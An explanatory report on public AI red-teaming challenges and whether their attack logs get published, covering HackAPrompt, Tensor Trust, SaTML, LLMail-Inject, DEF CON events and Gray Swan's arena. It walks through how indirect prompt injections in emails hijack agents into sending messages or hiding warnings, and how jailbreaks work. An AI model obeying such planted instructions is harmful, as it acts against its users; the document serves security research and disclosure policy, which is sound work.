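# Releasing attack logs from public AI red-teaming challenges

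## What is an attack log, and how does a public challenge produce one?

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out how it fails before someone malicious does. AI companies pay specialists to do this, and some researchers automate it. A public challenge is a game or competition in which anyone who registers can attack an AI system under set rules, sometimes for prize money.

The main argument for inviting a crowd is that fixed tests go out of date. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes testing an AI agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as sending email. The strongest attack in an existing test suite took control of the agent in 11% of trials, while attacks that American and British government testers wrote for that model succeeded in 81%. A later CAISI post, *Insights into AI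 Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, recommends competitions as a way to have many people write tailored attacks at once.

An adversarial interaction log, or attack log, is a record of people's attempts to make an AI system misbehave, with the system's responses and the outcome of each attempt. When a public challenge closes, its organiser holds a very large log. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models in one three-week competition, of which 8,648 succeeded. The organiser then has to decide what to publish. A full release lets anyone study the attacks, but also reuse them. If the organiser withholds the log, outsiders have to take its summary on trust.

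### The life of one attempt

Suppose a challenge uses an email assistant. A fictional user, Ana, asks the assistant to summarise this week's messages about the office picnic. The participant, Ben, has to make the assistant send the word "sandwiches" to an address that Ana never mentioned. Ben cannot talk to the assistant and can only send Ana an email.

1. Ben writes a message that looks like a note from a caterer and works into it an instruction meant for the assistant.
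2. The assistant searches Ana's inbox for messages relevant to her request. If Ben's message does not come up, the attempt ends there and the model never sees it.
3. A defence inspects the message. This might be a small program trained to spot planted instructions, or a second language model with the same job. It can block the message.
4. The model receives Ana's request and the retrieved emails together as one stretch of text, and acts. It may write an ordinary summary, or mention that one email looks odd, or send the word "sandwiches" to Ben's address.
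5. A judge decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a program, a model or a person. Here a few lines of code are enough, since they only need to compare the recipient and the text with the target.

Ben sees the result and tries again. Perhaps the search never surfaced his first message, the defence blocked his second, and the next eleven reached the model but had no effect before the fourteenth worked. The log then has fourteen rows for Ben, thirteen of them failures, which show what he changed each time and how far each version got. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a real challenge roughly like this.

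Nearly all the attacks in a public challenge's log fail. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that merged twenty public attack datasets, found that about 2% of the distinct attacks in two public challenges achieved their goal.

Some challenges judge only the attacks that participants choose to submit. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, each try at an attack was an attempt, and the participant saw the agent's response without a verdict. An attempt became a submission when the participant asked to have it judged. People could try many variants in private and submit only the promising ones, and they did so, with about four attempts in the log for every submission.

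### What the log records

No standard format exists, but most of what a log can usefully hold falls under these headings.

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Attack text | Studying how people build attacks, and replay: running a logged attack again, on the same system or another |
| Task or goal | Knowing what the attack was supposed to achieve |
| Model response, including any actions | Checking the judge, and seeing how a failed attack failed |
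| Target model and exact version | Replaying the attack on the right system |
| Defence settings | Separating a weak model from a weak filter |
| Outcome, ideally stage by stage | Counting successes and locating failures |
| Participant or team code | Following one person's attempts in sequence |
| Time | Putting attempts in order, and spotting copied attacks |
| Practice or scored round | Keeping warm-up attempts out of the results |

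The response and defence fields matter because they can show why an attack failed. In a 2024 challenge at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, teams wrote defences to protect a secret string and other teams tried to extract it. The data card in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* describes records that include the whole conversation and the model's reply before and after each filter. In one failed attack it prints, the model revealed the secret, but a filter then replaced the reply. A researcher with only an outcome column would have counted this as the model resisting the attack.

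Other logs contain less information. The practice log from HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, has columns for the user's text, the model's name and answer, the answer the attacker wanted, a timestamp and a session code (*Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, 2025).

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Ben's attack is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model override the instructions of its application or user. It is indirect because he hid the text in material the model reads. It would have been direct if he had typed it into the assistant's chat window. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, telling the recruiter's software to approve it. The trick works because a language model receives instructions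 and data as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training or safeguards are meant to refuse. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which Willison (2024) objected to early on. The two overlap, but Damianakis and Psounis give examples of each without the other. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection, but it isn't a jailbreak because it breaks no safety rule. Coaxing forbidden content out of a bare model, outside any application, is only a jailbreak, since there are no instructions from anyone else to override.

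A successful row in an injection log may contain nothing worse than a misdirected email, whereas one in a jailbreak log may contain the harmful answer itself. An organiser who withholds the attack text but publishes the responses therefore protects an injection log reasonably well but a jailbreak log hardly at all.

### Counting successes

The main figure reported from a challenge is usually the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. The rate depends on what counts as an attack tried. Suppose a challenge has 10 tasks, and participants make 200 attempts and submit 40 of them. Eight succeed, spread over five tasks. The success rate is 4% if every attempt counts, or 20% if only submissions count. In both cases, participants have broken 50% of the tasks.

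Real logs show the same spread. The counts that Dziemian and colleagues give imply that 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. The lower figure counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, though some might have passed. The higher figure covers only attacks that participants had already seen work or nearly work. In the SaTML challenge, attackers extracted the secret in 5,461 of 137,063 chats, or 4%. They succeeded at least once in 610 of the 1,186 pairings of an attacking team with a defence, or 51%, and that figure would matter more to somebody choosing a defence.

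Repetition changes the rate too, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. If an attack works with probability *p* on a single try, the chance that it works at least once in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published result in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request, while the second had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison provides little evidence about which method is better.

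CAISI measured the effect of repetition on five tasks and found that average success rose from 57% on one try to 80% over 25. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each try, the formula would give practically 100% over 25 tries, so the tasks must have differed a great deal. If the tries were independent, at least one task had a chance of about 6% or less on each try, well below the average.

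The judge also makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. When true success is rare, the second term can be much larger than the first. If the true rate is 2%, and the judge recognises 95% of real successes and wrongly passes 2% of failures, the measured rate is 3.9% and about half of the recorded successes are actually failures.

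How much this matters depends on the challenge. Checking whether a team guessed a secret string leaves little room for error. Dziemian and colleagues needed more than a simple check because their attacks also had to stay hidden from the user. In most of their scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model then scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, with 7 as the threshold. They chose that threshold based on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A reader would need the responses, not just the published rate, to rescore the attacks with a threshold of 6 or 8.

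Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as the model, so changing any of those four changes the rate even if the model stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues add that a bad comparison usually can't be repaired afterwards unless the experimenters logged their data in fine detail. This is a good reason to keep a detailed log and some reason to share it.

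### Bug reports, benchmarks and ordinary chat logs

Three other kinds of record look similar, and arguments about releasing them do not carry over cleanly.

A bug report documents one flaw for the party that can fix it and leaves out the attempts that failed. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which takes such reports from outside researchers, requires that an injection planted by a third party reproduce at least 50% of the time. Few rows of a challenge log would come close to that rate, and even many of the successful attacks are probably one-off results.

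A fixed benchmark is a set of attacks that testers run unchanged against one model after another. Organisers often build one by selecting attacks from a log. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the organisers of an earlier competition filtered its submissions with a stricter judge, then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and target behaviour, ending with 4,700. The resulting benchmark is convenient for testing, but it leaves out the failed attacks and the order in which people tried things. Because each combination is capped at five, it also doesn't show which weaknesses participants found most often.

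A log of ordinary chats records what people do with a chatbot when nobody has asked them to break it. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) released about a million conversations from a free chatbot service. In a sample of the English ones, 62% were requests for help with writing, and another 20% involved analysis or coding. The seven best-known jailbreak prompts also appear in the data, 9,845 times in total. But the users had declared no goal and there was no judge, so the researchers had to infer success from whether a toxicity filter flagged the reply. A challenge log, by contrast, includes the goal in every row. Its participants also knew they were making attacks, though they may not have expected strangers to read every attempt.

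### What an organiser can release

The options run from everything to nothing, with a good many stops between:

- the whole log, free to download, as the SaTML organisers chose;
- the log with some fields or rows removed, such as participant codes or attacks on models still in use;
- gated access, meaning release only to people who identify themselves, accept terms or are approved;
- private sharing with the companies whose models participants attacked, or with government institutes;
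- a testing service, in which the organiser keeps the attacks and runs them on other people's models;
- the challenge software without the attacks;
- summary statistics, or no publication at all.

An organiser can share attack logs in several ways at once. Dziemian and colleagues published their test software without the attack text, along with 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, a model anyone can download, but on none of the closed commercial models. They offer tests against a larger private set on request. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on the downloadable ones, and the American and British government institutes received the full data.

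Four considerations bear on the choice. The first is research value, or what people can learn from the log that they could not learn from a summary. The second is reproducibility, or whether others can check the organiser's results and rerun the attacks. The third, attacker uplift, weighs against the first two. It is how much more an attacker can do, or how much more easily, with the log than without it. The fourth is participants' privacy, since replacing names with codes does not make people anonymous. For example, WildChat identifies its users only by a scrambled form of their internet address, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used that field to link conversations that probably came from the same person.

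The columns that make a log useful to researchers also make it risky to release. Replaying an attack requires its text, which is also the part an attacker would want. Studying how people adapt after a failure requires participant codes and times, which are the fields most likely to identify someone.

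## Which challenges have published their logs in full?

Organisers have published at least eight large attack logs since 2022, and most are free to download. In the biggest ones, participants had a harmless goal, such as making a chatbot print a set phrase. Logs of people trying to get harmful answers are smaller, although the first was published before any of these games began.

### Attempts to get harmful answers

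The earliest of the eight logs came from paid workers, not from a public challenge. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, which makes Claude, hired 324 Americans through two online job platforms to get an AI assistant to say harmful things in conversation. The workers chose their own topics. The assistant ran on one of 12 Anthropic models, four versions in each of three sizes, and nobody told the workers which one they were talking to.

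After each message the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train another model to score how harmless a reply was, then used the scores to make safer assistants. It trained the scoring model on conversations with a single version of the assistant, which is why that version accounts for 17,739 of the 38,961 conversations in the log. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

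Anthropic put the conversations on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, in August 2022 for anyone to download. Each comes with the worker's own rating of how well the attack went, the harmlessness score, the size and type of the model, and a code number for the worker. The team removed conversations that matched a filter for personal details such as phone numbers. It did not release the scoring model.

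Ganguli and colleagues give arguments for and against publishing their data. They wanted to encourage researchers to share red-teaming results, and they expected others to use the data to build safety filters. Many outsiders also couldn't afford to collect such data themselves, since the workers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineers and computing raised the total at least tenfold. The risks were that somebody could pick out nasty examples to embarrass the company, find unnoticed weaknesses in deployed systems, or train a deliberately harmful model on the conversations. An independent researcher had done something similar in June 2022, training a model on posts from a notoriously offensive online forum and then deploying it.

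Before deciding, the team consulted academics and people at three companies deploying language models, who generally favoured release. The team still thought a neutral forum would be a better place to discuss such questions. The risk to deployed systems was fairly indirect, because the workers had attacked Anthropic's own research models and an attacker would have had to transfer the methods to someone else's product.

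The same paper helped a group called AI Village organise a much more public event, where attendees at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, would attack AI models. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* says the organisers sent DEF CON Anthropic's paper when they asked for permission, because producing hate speech on site would break the convention's code of conduct. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people began posting its worst answers, the AI companies lost interest, and the organisers decided to cancel. They revived the plan after a successful trial event and with support from the White House. Negotiations with the companies added two further conditions. The organisers would hide which model was which, and disclosure would come six months after the convention, through a process like the one for software flaws.

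The event took place in August 2023. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* names the eight model makers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints parts of the organisers' report. According to that report, 2,244 participants held over 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, from misinformation to human rights.

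By spring 2024 the conversations were on the GitHub page of Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, without the models' names. The organisers called the dataset "semi-public". The missing names made the dataset harder to analyse because some companies had provided research models with little safety training, while others had provided a model with extra safeguards around it. A reader who finds a successful attack in the log can't tell which kind of system it worked against.

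The 2024 event avoided this problem by having a single target, the open model OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants produced 200 reports over two days. Each report had to argue that the system failed to behave as its documentation promised, and most participants attacked its safety filter, WildGuard. The organisers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could mislead the judges by showing them only the failures. Dreadnode, the startup that supplied the interface, lists the log on Hugging Face. The log has about 121,000 rows, and Dreadnode last updated it on 20 September 2024, roughly six weeks after the event.

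The rules changed partway through the challenge this log records. During the first day the judges introduced a $50 reward for interesting single prompts, and participants submitted many jailbreaks. At the end of that day the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks and instead offered $500 for evidence of a more general failure. They also discovered that the organisers had set up WildGuard more permissively than expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system asked OLMo again with added instructions to refuse. A stricter set-up would have guaranteed a refusal. Some of the successes in the log were probably due more to that setting than to OLMo.

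McGregor and colleagues did not settle what organisers should disclose after such events, or when. Publishing a flaw warns users, but it also shows attackers how to exploit the flaw until somebody fixes it. The stakes were lower for OLMo than for a commercial service, because anyone could already download the model and attack it for as long as they liked.

### Games with harmless goals

HackAPrompt ran in May and June 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes its ten tasks, which were modelled on real applications such as a translation bot and a story generator. Participants added their own text to the application's prompt to try to make the model print "I have been PWNED" or reveal a made-up key. They could choose GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which OpenAI sold access to, or FlanT5-XXL, which anyone can download. Over 2,800 people from more than 50 countries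 competed for $37,500 in prizes.

The organisers chose these goals because a program could check them and because they did not want participants to generate anything truly harmful. A successful attack scored *d* × (*C* − *L*), where *d* is the difficulty of the task from 1 to 10, *C* is a constant and *L* is the length of the prompt. Attacks on GPT-3.5 scored double, and there was a separate prize for FlanT5-XXL. The log reflects these incentives. About half of the practice prompts targeted GPT-3.5, two fifths targeted FlanT5-XXL and only a tenth targeted GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was the default.

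HackAPrompt's published log has two parts. One contains 560,161 practice prompts, of which 7.7% succeeded, and the other contains 41,596 prompts from scored entries, of which 83.2% succeeded. The total is 601,757, which rounds to the 602,000 rows listed on the Hugging Face page. The datasheet at the end of the paper gives higher counts for both parts, so anyone who needs an exact figure would have to count the rows.

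Schulhoff and colleagues published the prompts as they had collected them, without first giving the companies exclusive access. They had told their sponsors, including OpenAI, about this plan before the competition started. They argued that jailbreaks were already easy to find online, that the data contained nothing that could cause damage, and that publication would make companies more careful in using language models.

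The argument that jailbreaks were already easy to find was reasonable in 2023, but it would not justify releasing attacks that work on a model that resists all publicly known ones. The argument that the content is harmless applies much better to the models' answers than to the attacks. Schulhoff and colleagues themselves explain that an attacker could replace the target phrase with a request for hateful text and keep the rest of the technique. They used the phrase as a stand-in for harmful output, and the better it represents such output, the less its harmlessness protects against misuse. The swap will often fail, though, because safety training trains models to refuse hateful requests but does little to make them refuse to print "I have been PWNED".

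In Tensor Trust, a browser game also released in 2023, players wrote both the attacks and the defences. *Tensor Trust* (2023) describes how each player set a secret access code and wrote instructions telling a model to guard it. Other players, who could see neither, tried to gain access by tricking the model into saying "access granted" straight away, or by getting it to reveal the code and then typing that in. The game determined success by comparing two strings of text, so the result was not open to dispute.

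*Tensor Trust* describes GPT-3.5 Turbo as the game's model, but players could also choose other models. According to *What Victims Take Away* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo was the defending model in 78% of the attacks that players made on each other, Anthropic's Claude Instant in 13% and Google's PaLM 2 in 8%. The researchers released the game's source code and over 563,000 attacks and 118,000 defences, with a number for each player and the time of each attack.

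Players had access to part of this log before its release, because the game showed them the text and outcome of every attack on their own account. This was meant to help them repair their defences, and the designers expected them to reuse successful attacks too. The public front page showed only account names and the amounts stolen.

The 2024 SaTML contest, in which teams guarded and stole secret strings, had a similar structure and fewer entrants. According to *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, 163 teams registered and 39 of them entered 72 defences, built on GPT-3.5 or on Llama-2 70B, a downloadable model from Meta. The organisers accepted 44 after checking that the model could still do ordinary tasks, because a model that refused everything would have been unbeatable. Attackers first practised against random secrets, then had a limited number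 of scored attempts against a fixed one.

The organisers published all 137,063 chats from the attack phase, the 44 defences and the software that ran the contest. Participants had agreed in advance to the publication of their chats. An outsider can rebuild nearly everything the attackers faced, apart from GPT-3.5, which only OpenAI can supply. The organisers wanted to fill a gap in the research, since most systems of this kind are proprietary and companies rarely disclose their weaknesses. They recognised that somebody could use the data to develop stronger attacks, or to train a model that breaks deployed defences automatically, but they considered the risk very limited because the data had a narrow focus.

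*LLMail-Inject* is the most elaborate of these games and the most like a real product. Participants attacked a simulated email assistant much as Ben did in the picnic example. In the hardest version, they had to make the assistant send a message containing a made-up profit forecast from another email in the inbox. They could see which stages of the attack had worked, but never the assistant's reply. The target models were Phi-3-medium, a downloadable model from Microsoft, and GPT-4o-mini, a commercial one from OpenAI.

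The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and had 40 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The organisers used data from it to strengthen the defences. They added a blocklist that rejected attacks from the main phase and close paraphrases, and opened a second phase with 24 combinations in March and April 2025. Across both phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, containing 208,095 distinct prompts.

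*LLMail-Inject* reports that the organisers released all the data they had collected, the platform and the details of the defences. One defence was Prompt Shield, a production-level filter from Microsoft. Several of the organisers worked for Microsoft, so the company helped to publish attacks on its own filter, although the organisers had switched to an updated version by the second phase. They released so much because existing tests relied on 100 to 1,000 attacks written from fixed templates, which did not reflect the variety of real attacks.

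### The second HackAPrompt

Learn Prompting, the team behind HackAPrompt, ran a second competition in 2025 with separate tracks. It announced the $100,000 contest with OpenAI, including a track on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives. Another track was named after Pliny, a well-known pseudonymous writer of jailbreaks.

In June 2026, HackAPrompt's Hugging Face page listed only two datasets: the 2023 log and about 16,900 rows from the Pliny track, last updated in July 2025. It listed nothing from the weapons track, though OpenAI may have received that track's log as the organisers' partner.

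OpenAI also held its own red-teaming challenge in 2025, on the competition site Kaggle, against its downloadable model gpt-oss-20b. It promised a report and a dataset based on validated findings. These would be useful, but they would cover much less than a full log because validated findings leave out failed attempts.

### The releases compared

| Release | Goal | Targets | People | Size | What is public |
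|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues, 2022 | Any harmful reply | 12 Anthropic research models | 324 paid workers | 38,961 conversations | Conversations, minus those that matched a personal-data filter |
| DEF CON 2023 | Failures on 21 topics, including misinformation | Models from eight companies | 2,244 | Over 17,000 conversations | Conversations without model names |
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Print a phrase or reveal a made-up key | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, FlanT5-XXL | Over 2,800 | About 602,000 prompts | Practice and scored prompts |
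| Tensor Trust, 2023 | Gain access to a game account | Mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | Over 563,000 attacks and 118,000 defences | Attacks, defences and game code |
| SaTML, 2024 | Reveal a made-up secret | GPT-3.5, Llama-2 70B | 163 teams registered | 137,063 chats | Attack-phase chats, defences and platform |
| DEF CON 2024 | Show that the system breaks its documentation | OLMo with WildGuard | 495 | About 121,000 rows | Log on Hugging Face |
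| *LLMail-Inject*, 2024–25 | Make an assistant send an unrequested email | Phi-3-medium, GPT-4o-mini | 839 | 461,640 attempts | All attempts, defence details and platform |
| HackAPrompt 2.0, Pliny track, 2025 | – | – | – | About 16,900 rows | Log on Hugging Face |

The sizes in this table are not directly comparable because a row might be one prompt, one email or a multi-turn conversation, and people often repeat themselves. In *LLMail-Inject*, 45% of the attempts were distinct. In the SaTML data, only 30% of the chats begin with a distinct message, partly because teams tried the same opening on one defence after another.

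### Precedents for current systems

HackAPrompt in 2023, Tensor Trust, SaTML and *LLMail-Inject* all had harmless goals, and together they account for about 90% of the roughly two million records in the table. Harmless goals make a full release much easier, because the models' answers contain nothing that needs hiding. They also make these logs less representative of others. Most of the attacks are prompt injections, and comparatively few also had to work as jailbreaks. The release of HackAPrompt's log isn't evidence that a log of weapons questions would be fine to publish.

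The precedents for full release are stronger for prompt injection, but even there, attacks written for a game with a harmless goal can still be useful outside it. The Tensor Trust researchers found that strategies from their data made it easier to attack real applications quite unlike the game.

Each of the four games included a commercial model that people were paying to use at the time, so the use of obsolete or open models only partly explains why organisers felt free to publish. None of the games used OpenAI's strongest model, however. GPT-4 was already out when HackAPrompt began, and *LLMail-Inject* used GPT-4o mini rather than GPT-4o. Because the targets were some way behind the frontier, a break in one of them revealed less about what an attacker could do with the best system available.

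Of the four, *LLMail-Inject* most closely resembles the AI agents that companies now sell, because only its model could take an action. That action was limited, though, to sending one email from a fictional inbox. A log of attacks on an agent with access to real files or payments would raise questions that the *LLMail-Inject* organisers did not have to face.

Anthropic and the Allen Institute published attacks on their own models, Microsoft helped run *LLMail-Inject*, and OpenAI sponsored HackAPrompt knowing that the organisers meant to release everything. A company that has agreed to publication beforehand can prepare for it, so these cases offer little guidance to an organiser whose participants have broken a competitor's product, or the product of a company that objects.

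The 2023 DEF CON event came closest to that situation, with harmful topics and models from eight companies, several of them direct rivals. Its data also came with the most conditions, including a six-month wait and the removal of the models' names. None of the eight releases, except perhaps the small Pliny set, is a complete log of people getting harmful answers from named commercial models.

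## Which challenges have kept attacks back, and why?

The published logs mostly don't cover the strongest commercial models. People have attacked those models in public challenges too, but the organisers have kept nearly all the successful attacks to themselves or shared them only privately. The best-documented case is Gray Swan, an AI security company that runs contests in which people attack current models from most of the large AI companies.

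### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Dziemian and colleagues describe Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition. Its 464 participants competed for $40,000 by planting instructions in material that an AI agent would read. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that used tools such as email or smart-home controls, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operated a computer through its screen. In one, participants had to get an assistant sorting a user's email to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it.

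Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks from the 8,648 that succeeded, sampling up to nine for each model in each scenario.

When Gray Swan published the results in March 2026, it gave different groups different parts of this material.

| Who | What they get |
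|---|---|
| Anyone | The test software, with its scenarios and judges, and 95 attacks on the downloadable model Qwen |
| Anyone who asks | A test of their model against the full benchmark, which Gray Swan runs |
| Companies that took part | All attacks on their own models and on the downloadable ones |
| The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | The full log |

The 95 public attacks are about 1% of the successful ones. All of them worked on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B, and none worked on a closed model, one that people can use only through its maker's service. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) gives this as the reason they were safe to publish.

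The filter is sensible, but it could let some dangerous attacks through. Gray Swan apparently ran each attack only once on each model, because there were too many to repeat, and an attack that fails once may work on a later try. If an attack had an independent 5% chance of working on each of the competition's nine closed models, it would fail on all nine, and so count as safe, 63% of the time (0.95^9).

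The filter also benefits the companies more than the public. Anyone who runs an email agent on Qwen now faces 95 published attacks that have worked on the model, and Alibaba can't update copies on other people's servers. The public sample is also less useful to researchers because it leaves out every attack known to have worked on a closed model.

According to Dziemian, Gray Swan shared part of the rest with the companies so that they could train defences, and withheld part from them to keep the benchmark useful for future tests. These aims conflict to some extent. Anthropic, for example, can train on every attack that beat a Claude model, including some in the benchmark. The only part of the test it has not seen is the attacks on other companies' closed models.

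Outsiders also can't check the ranking of models properly. Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design and on the paper, and an Anthropic model came first. Nothing suggests that this affected the result, and Gray Swan took the useful precaution of hiding the models' names and shuffling their order for each participant. But nobody outside the arrangement can rescore the replies with a different judge or see whether some models faced better attacks than others. The two government institutes could do both, but they aren't fully independent either, since both commented on the scoring and had staff who co-wrote the paper.

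### Later and earlier Gray Swan contests

Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models. At least one outside company has also used the benchmark. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the first downloadable model from the American company Reflection AI, lists the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena among the outside tests run on Beam before its release.

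A much larger contest opened on 20 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection put up $300,000 in prizes, and that new scenarios would appear each week until 2 November. It is unclear how much of the log will become public. If Gray Swan follows its March policy and again publishes attacks on downloadable models that failed on closed ones, the public log might consist largely of attacks on Beam, the model made by Reflection, which helped fund the contest.

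Participants' consent is unlikely to be the obstacle. Under the Arena's terms before its October redesign, anyone who entered gave Gray Swan and its partners an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use and share the entry for any purpose, which would cover publishing the whole log. The same terms barred participants from discussing or sharing their jailbreaks until Gray Swan had awarded all the prizes, unless a challenge had other rules.

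Gray Swan did not release the log of the agent challenge of March and April 2025, the source of the 4,700-attack benchmark described earlier. It did publish the results and an account of the benchmark. Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming* reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, and that 62,000 succeeded. That is more than six times as many attempts as in the 2026 Arena. The British institute sponsored the challenge along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

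Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* required participants to keep their submissions private until 30 days after the event. They could apparently publish their own attacks after that, but posts on personal websites would be a poor substitute for the full log, since few people would bother to post their failures. Gray Swan also hid the models' names, and participants who tried to identify the models risked disqualification.

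### Gandalf and b3

Lakera, another AI security company, runs a game called Gandalf in which players try to talk a chatbot into giving up a password. Lakera has published many of the attacks on Gandalf. Players also supplied the attacks for b3, a benchmark for AI agents that Bazinska and colleagues describe in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2026), but Lakera released only a lower-quality subset of those.

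Lakera compromised differently from Gray Swan, choosing attacks by how good they were rather than by which models they worked on. Anyone can run a b3-style test with the public subset, but they will probably find a lower success rate than Lakera does with the attacks it kept back. A company that tested its agent only on the public subset could overestimate how secure the agent is.

### Anthropic's test of its classifiers

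In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by new classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what goes into a model and what comes out. The challenge was to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, preferably with a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on all eight.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system over the week. Anthropic estimated that this took them roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

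Anthropic did not publish the conversations from the test, but it did publish how many people passed each level, the winners' names, the $55,000 it paid them, and the general types of attack that worked best, such as role-play and codes and ciphers. It also reported problems with its judge, a Claude model that compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. The judge had refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if it had run the judge again.

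The log would have supplied what the eight public releases lack, but it pairs the attacks that passed a level with detailed answers about chemical weapons.

### Private arenas and bounties

Some attacks stay unpublished because the organiser restricts who can take part. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies, sometimes using models without their usual safeguards. Kahn reports that participants in these arenas are vetted and sign nondisclosure agreements.

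A few months after publicly testing its classifiers, Anthropic (2025) opened an invitation-only bounty on an updated version. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It said it limited the number of participants so that it could respond to submissions quickly.

Private red-teaming can test things that an organiser could not responsibly show to everyone who registers for a public challenge. But outsiders may not know that a private log exists. With the Arena, people can at least tell what Gray Swan has withheld and argue about it.

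### Reasons for holding back

An organiser's most obvious worry is that the attacks still work on products people are using. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked across several scenarios with only small changes, including one that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Their paper describes the templates only in outline to prevent misuse.

With ordinary software, a researcher often waits until the maker has fixed a flaw before publishing the details. It's harder to say when an AI company has fixed a prompt injection, because the company can block the exact attacks in a log while small variations may still get through. In the Arena, successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. An organiser who waits until a model is secure may therefore never release the log. It's more realistic to wait until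 the attacks in the log stop working, which can be tested.

The Arena log probably makes the attacks look more dangerous to real products than they are, though. Gray Swan asked companies to switch off the filters that some of them normally run alongside their models. Participants could also read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. A criminal who copied an attack from the log would often face a filter, and would have to guess much of what the participants were told.

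Secrecy also keeps a benchmark useful. Once attacks are online, a company can train its model to resist those particular texts, either on purpose or by collecting them along with the rest of the web. The model's score then improves more than its security does. This is a good reason to keep a test set secret while people are using it, but organisers withhold much more than that. The Arena benchmark has 2,679 attacks, while the log has 271,588 attempts, most of them failures that would be no use as a test set. And if Gray Swan replaces its attacks every quarter, the old ones no longer need to be secret for this reason.

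Gray Swan also has a commercial reason to keep attacks back, although it doesn't cite this reason itself. *Test Safety at Scale*, a page for potential customers, promises tests against attacks that "haven't been published yet". A full public log would make that promise harder to keep. The company also sells Shade, an automated attacker, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* says Shade's training includes techniques from contest participants in the Arena.

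Gray Swan assured participants in the 2025 agent challenge that it did not train its own defences on their attacks. Shade is an attack tool, so using Arena techniques in it doesn't break that assurance, but some participants may not have understood the distinction. Gray Swan also has a conflict of interest, because it decides which attacks are too dangerous to release and profits when it withholds most of them. There is nothing wrong with a company earning money from a contest it organises, and the income may help keep the contests going. Gray Swan gave the full 2026 log to two government bodies, which can judge the danger for themselves. This makes it more credible that the company withholds attacks for safety.

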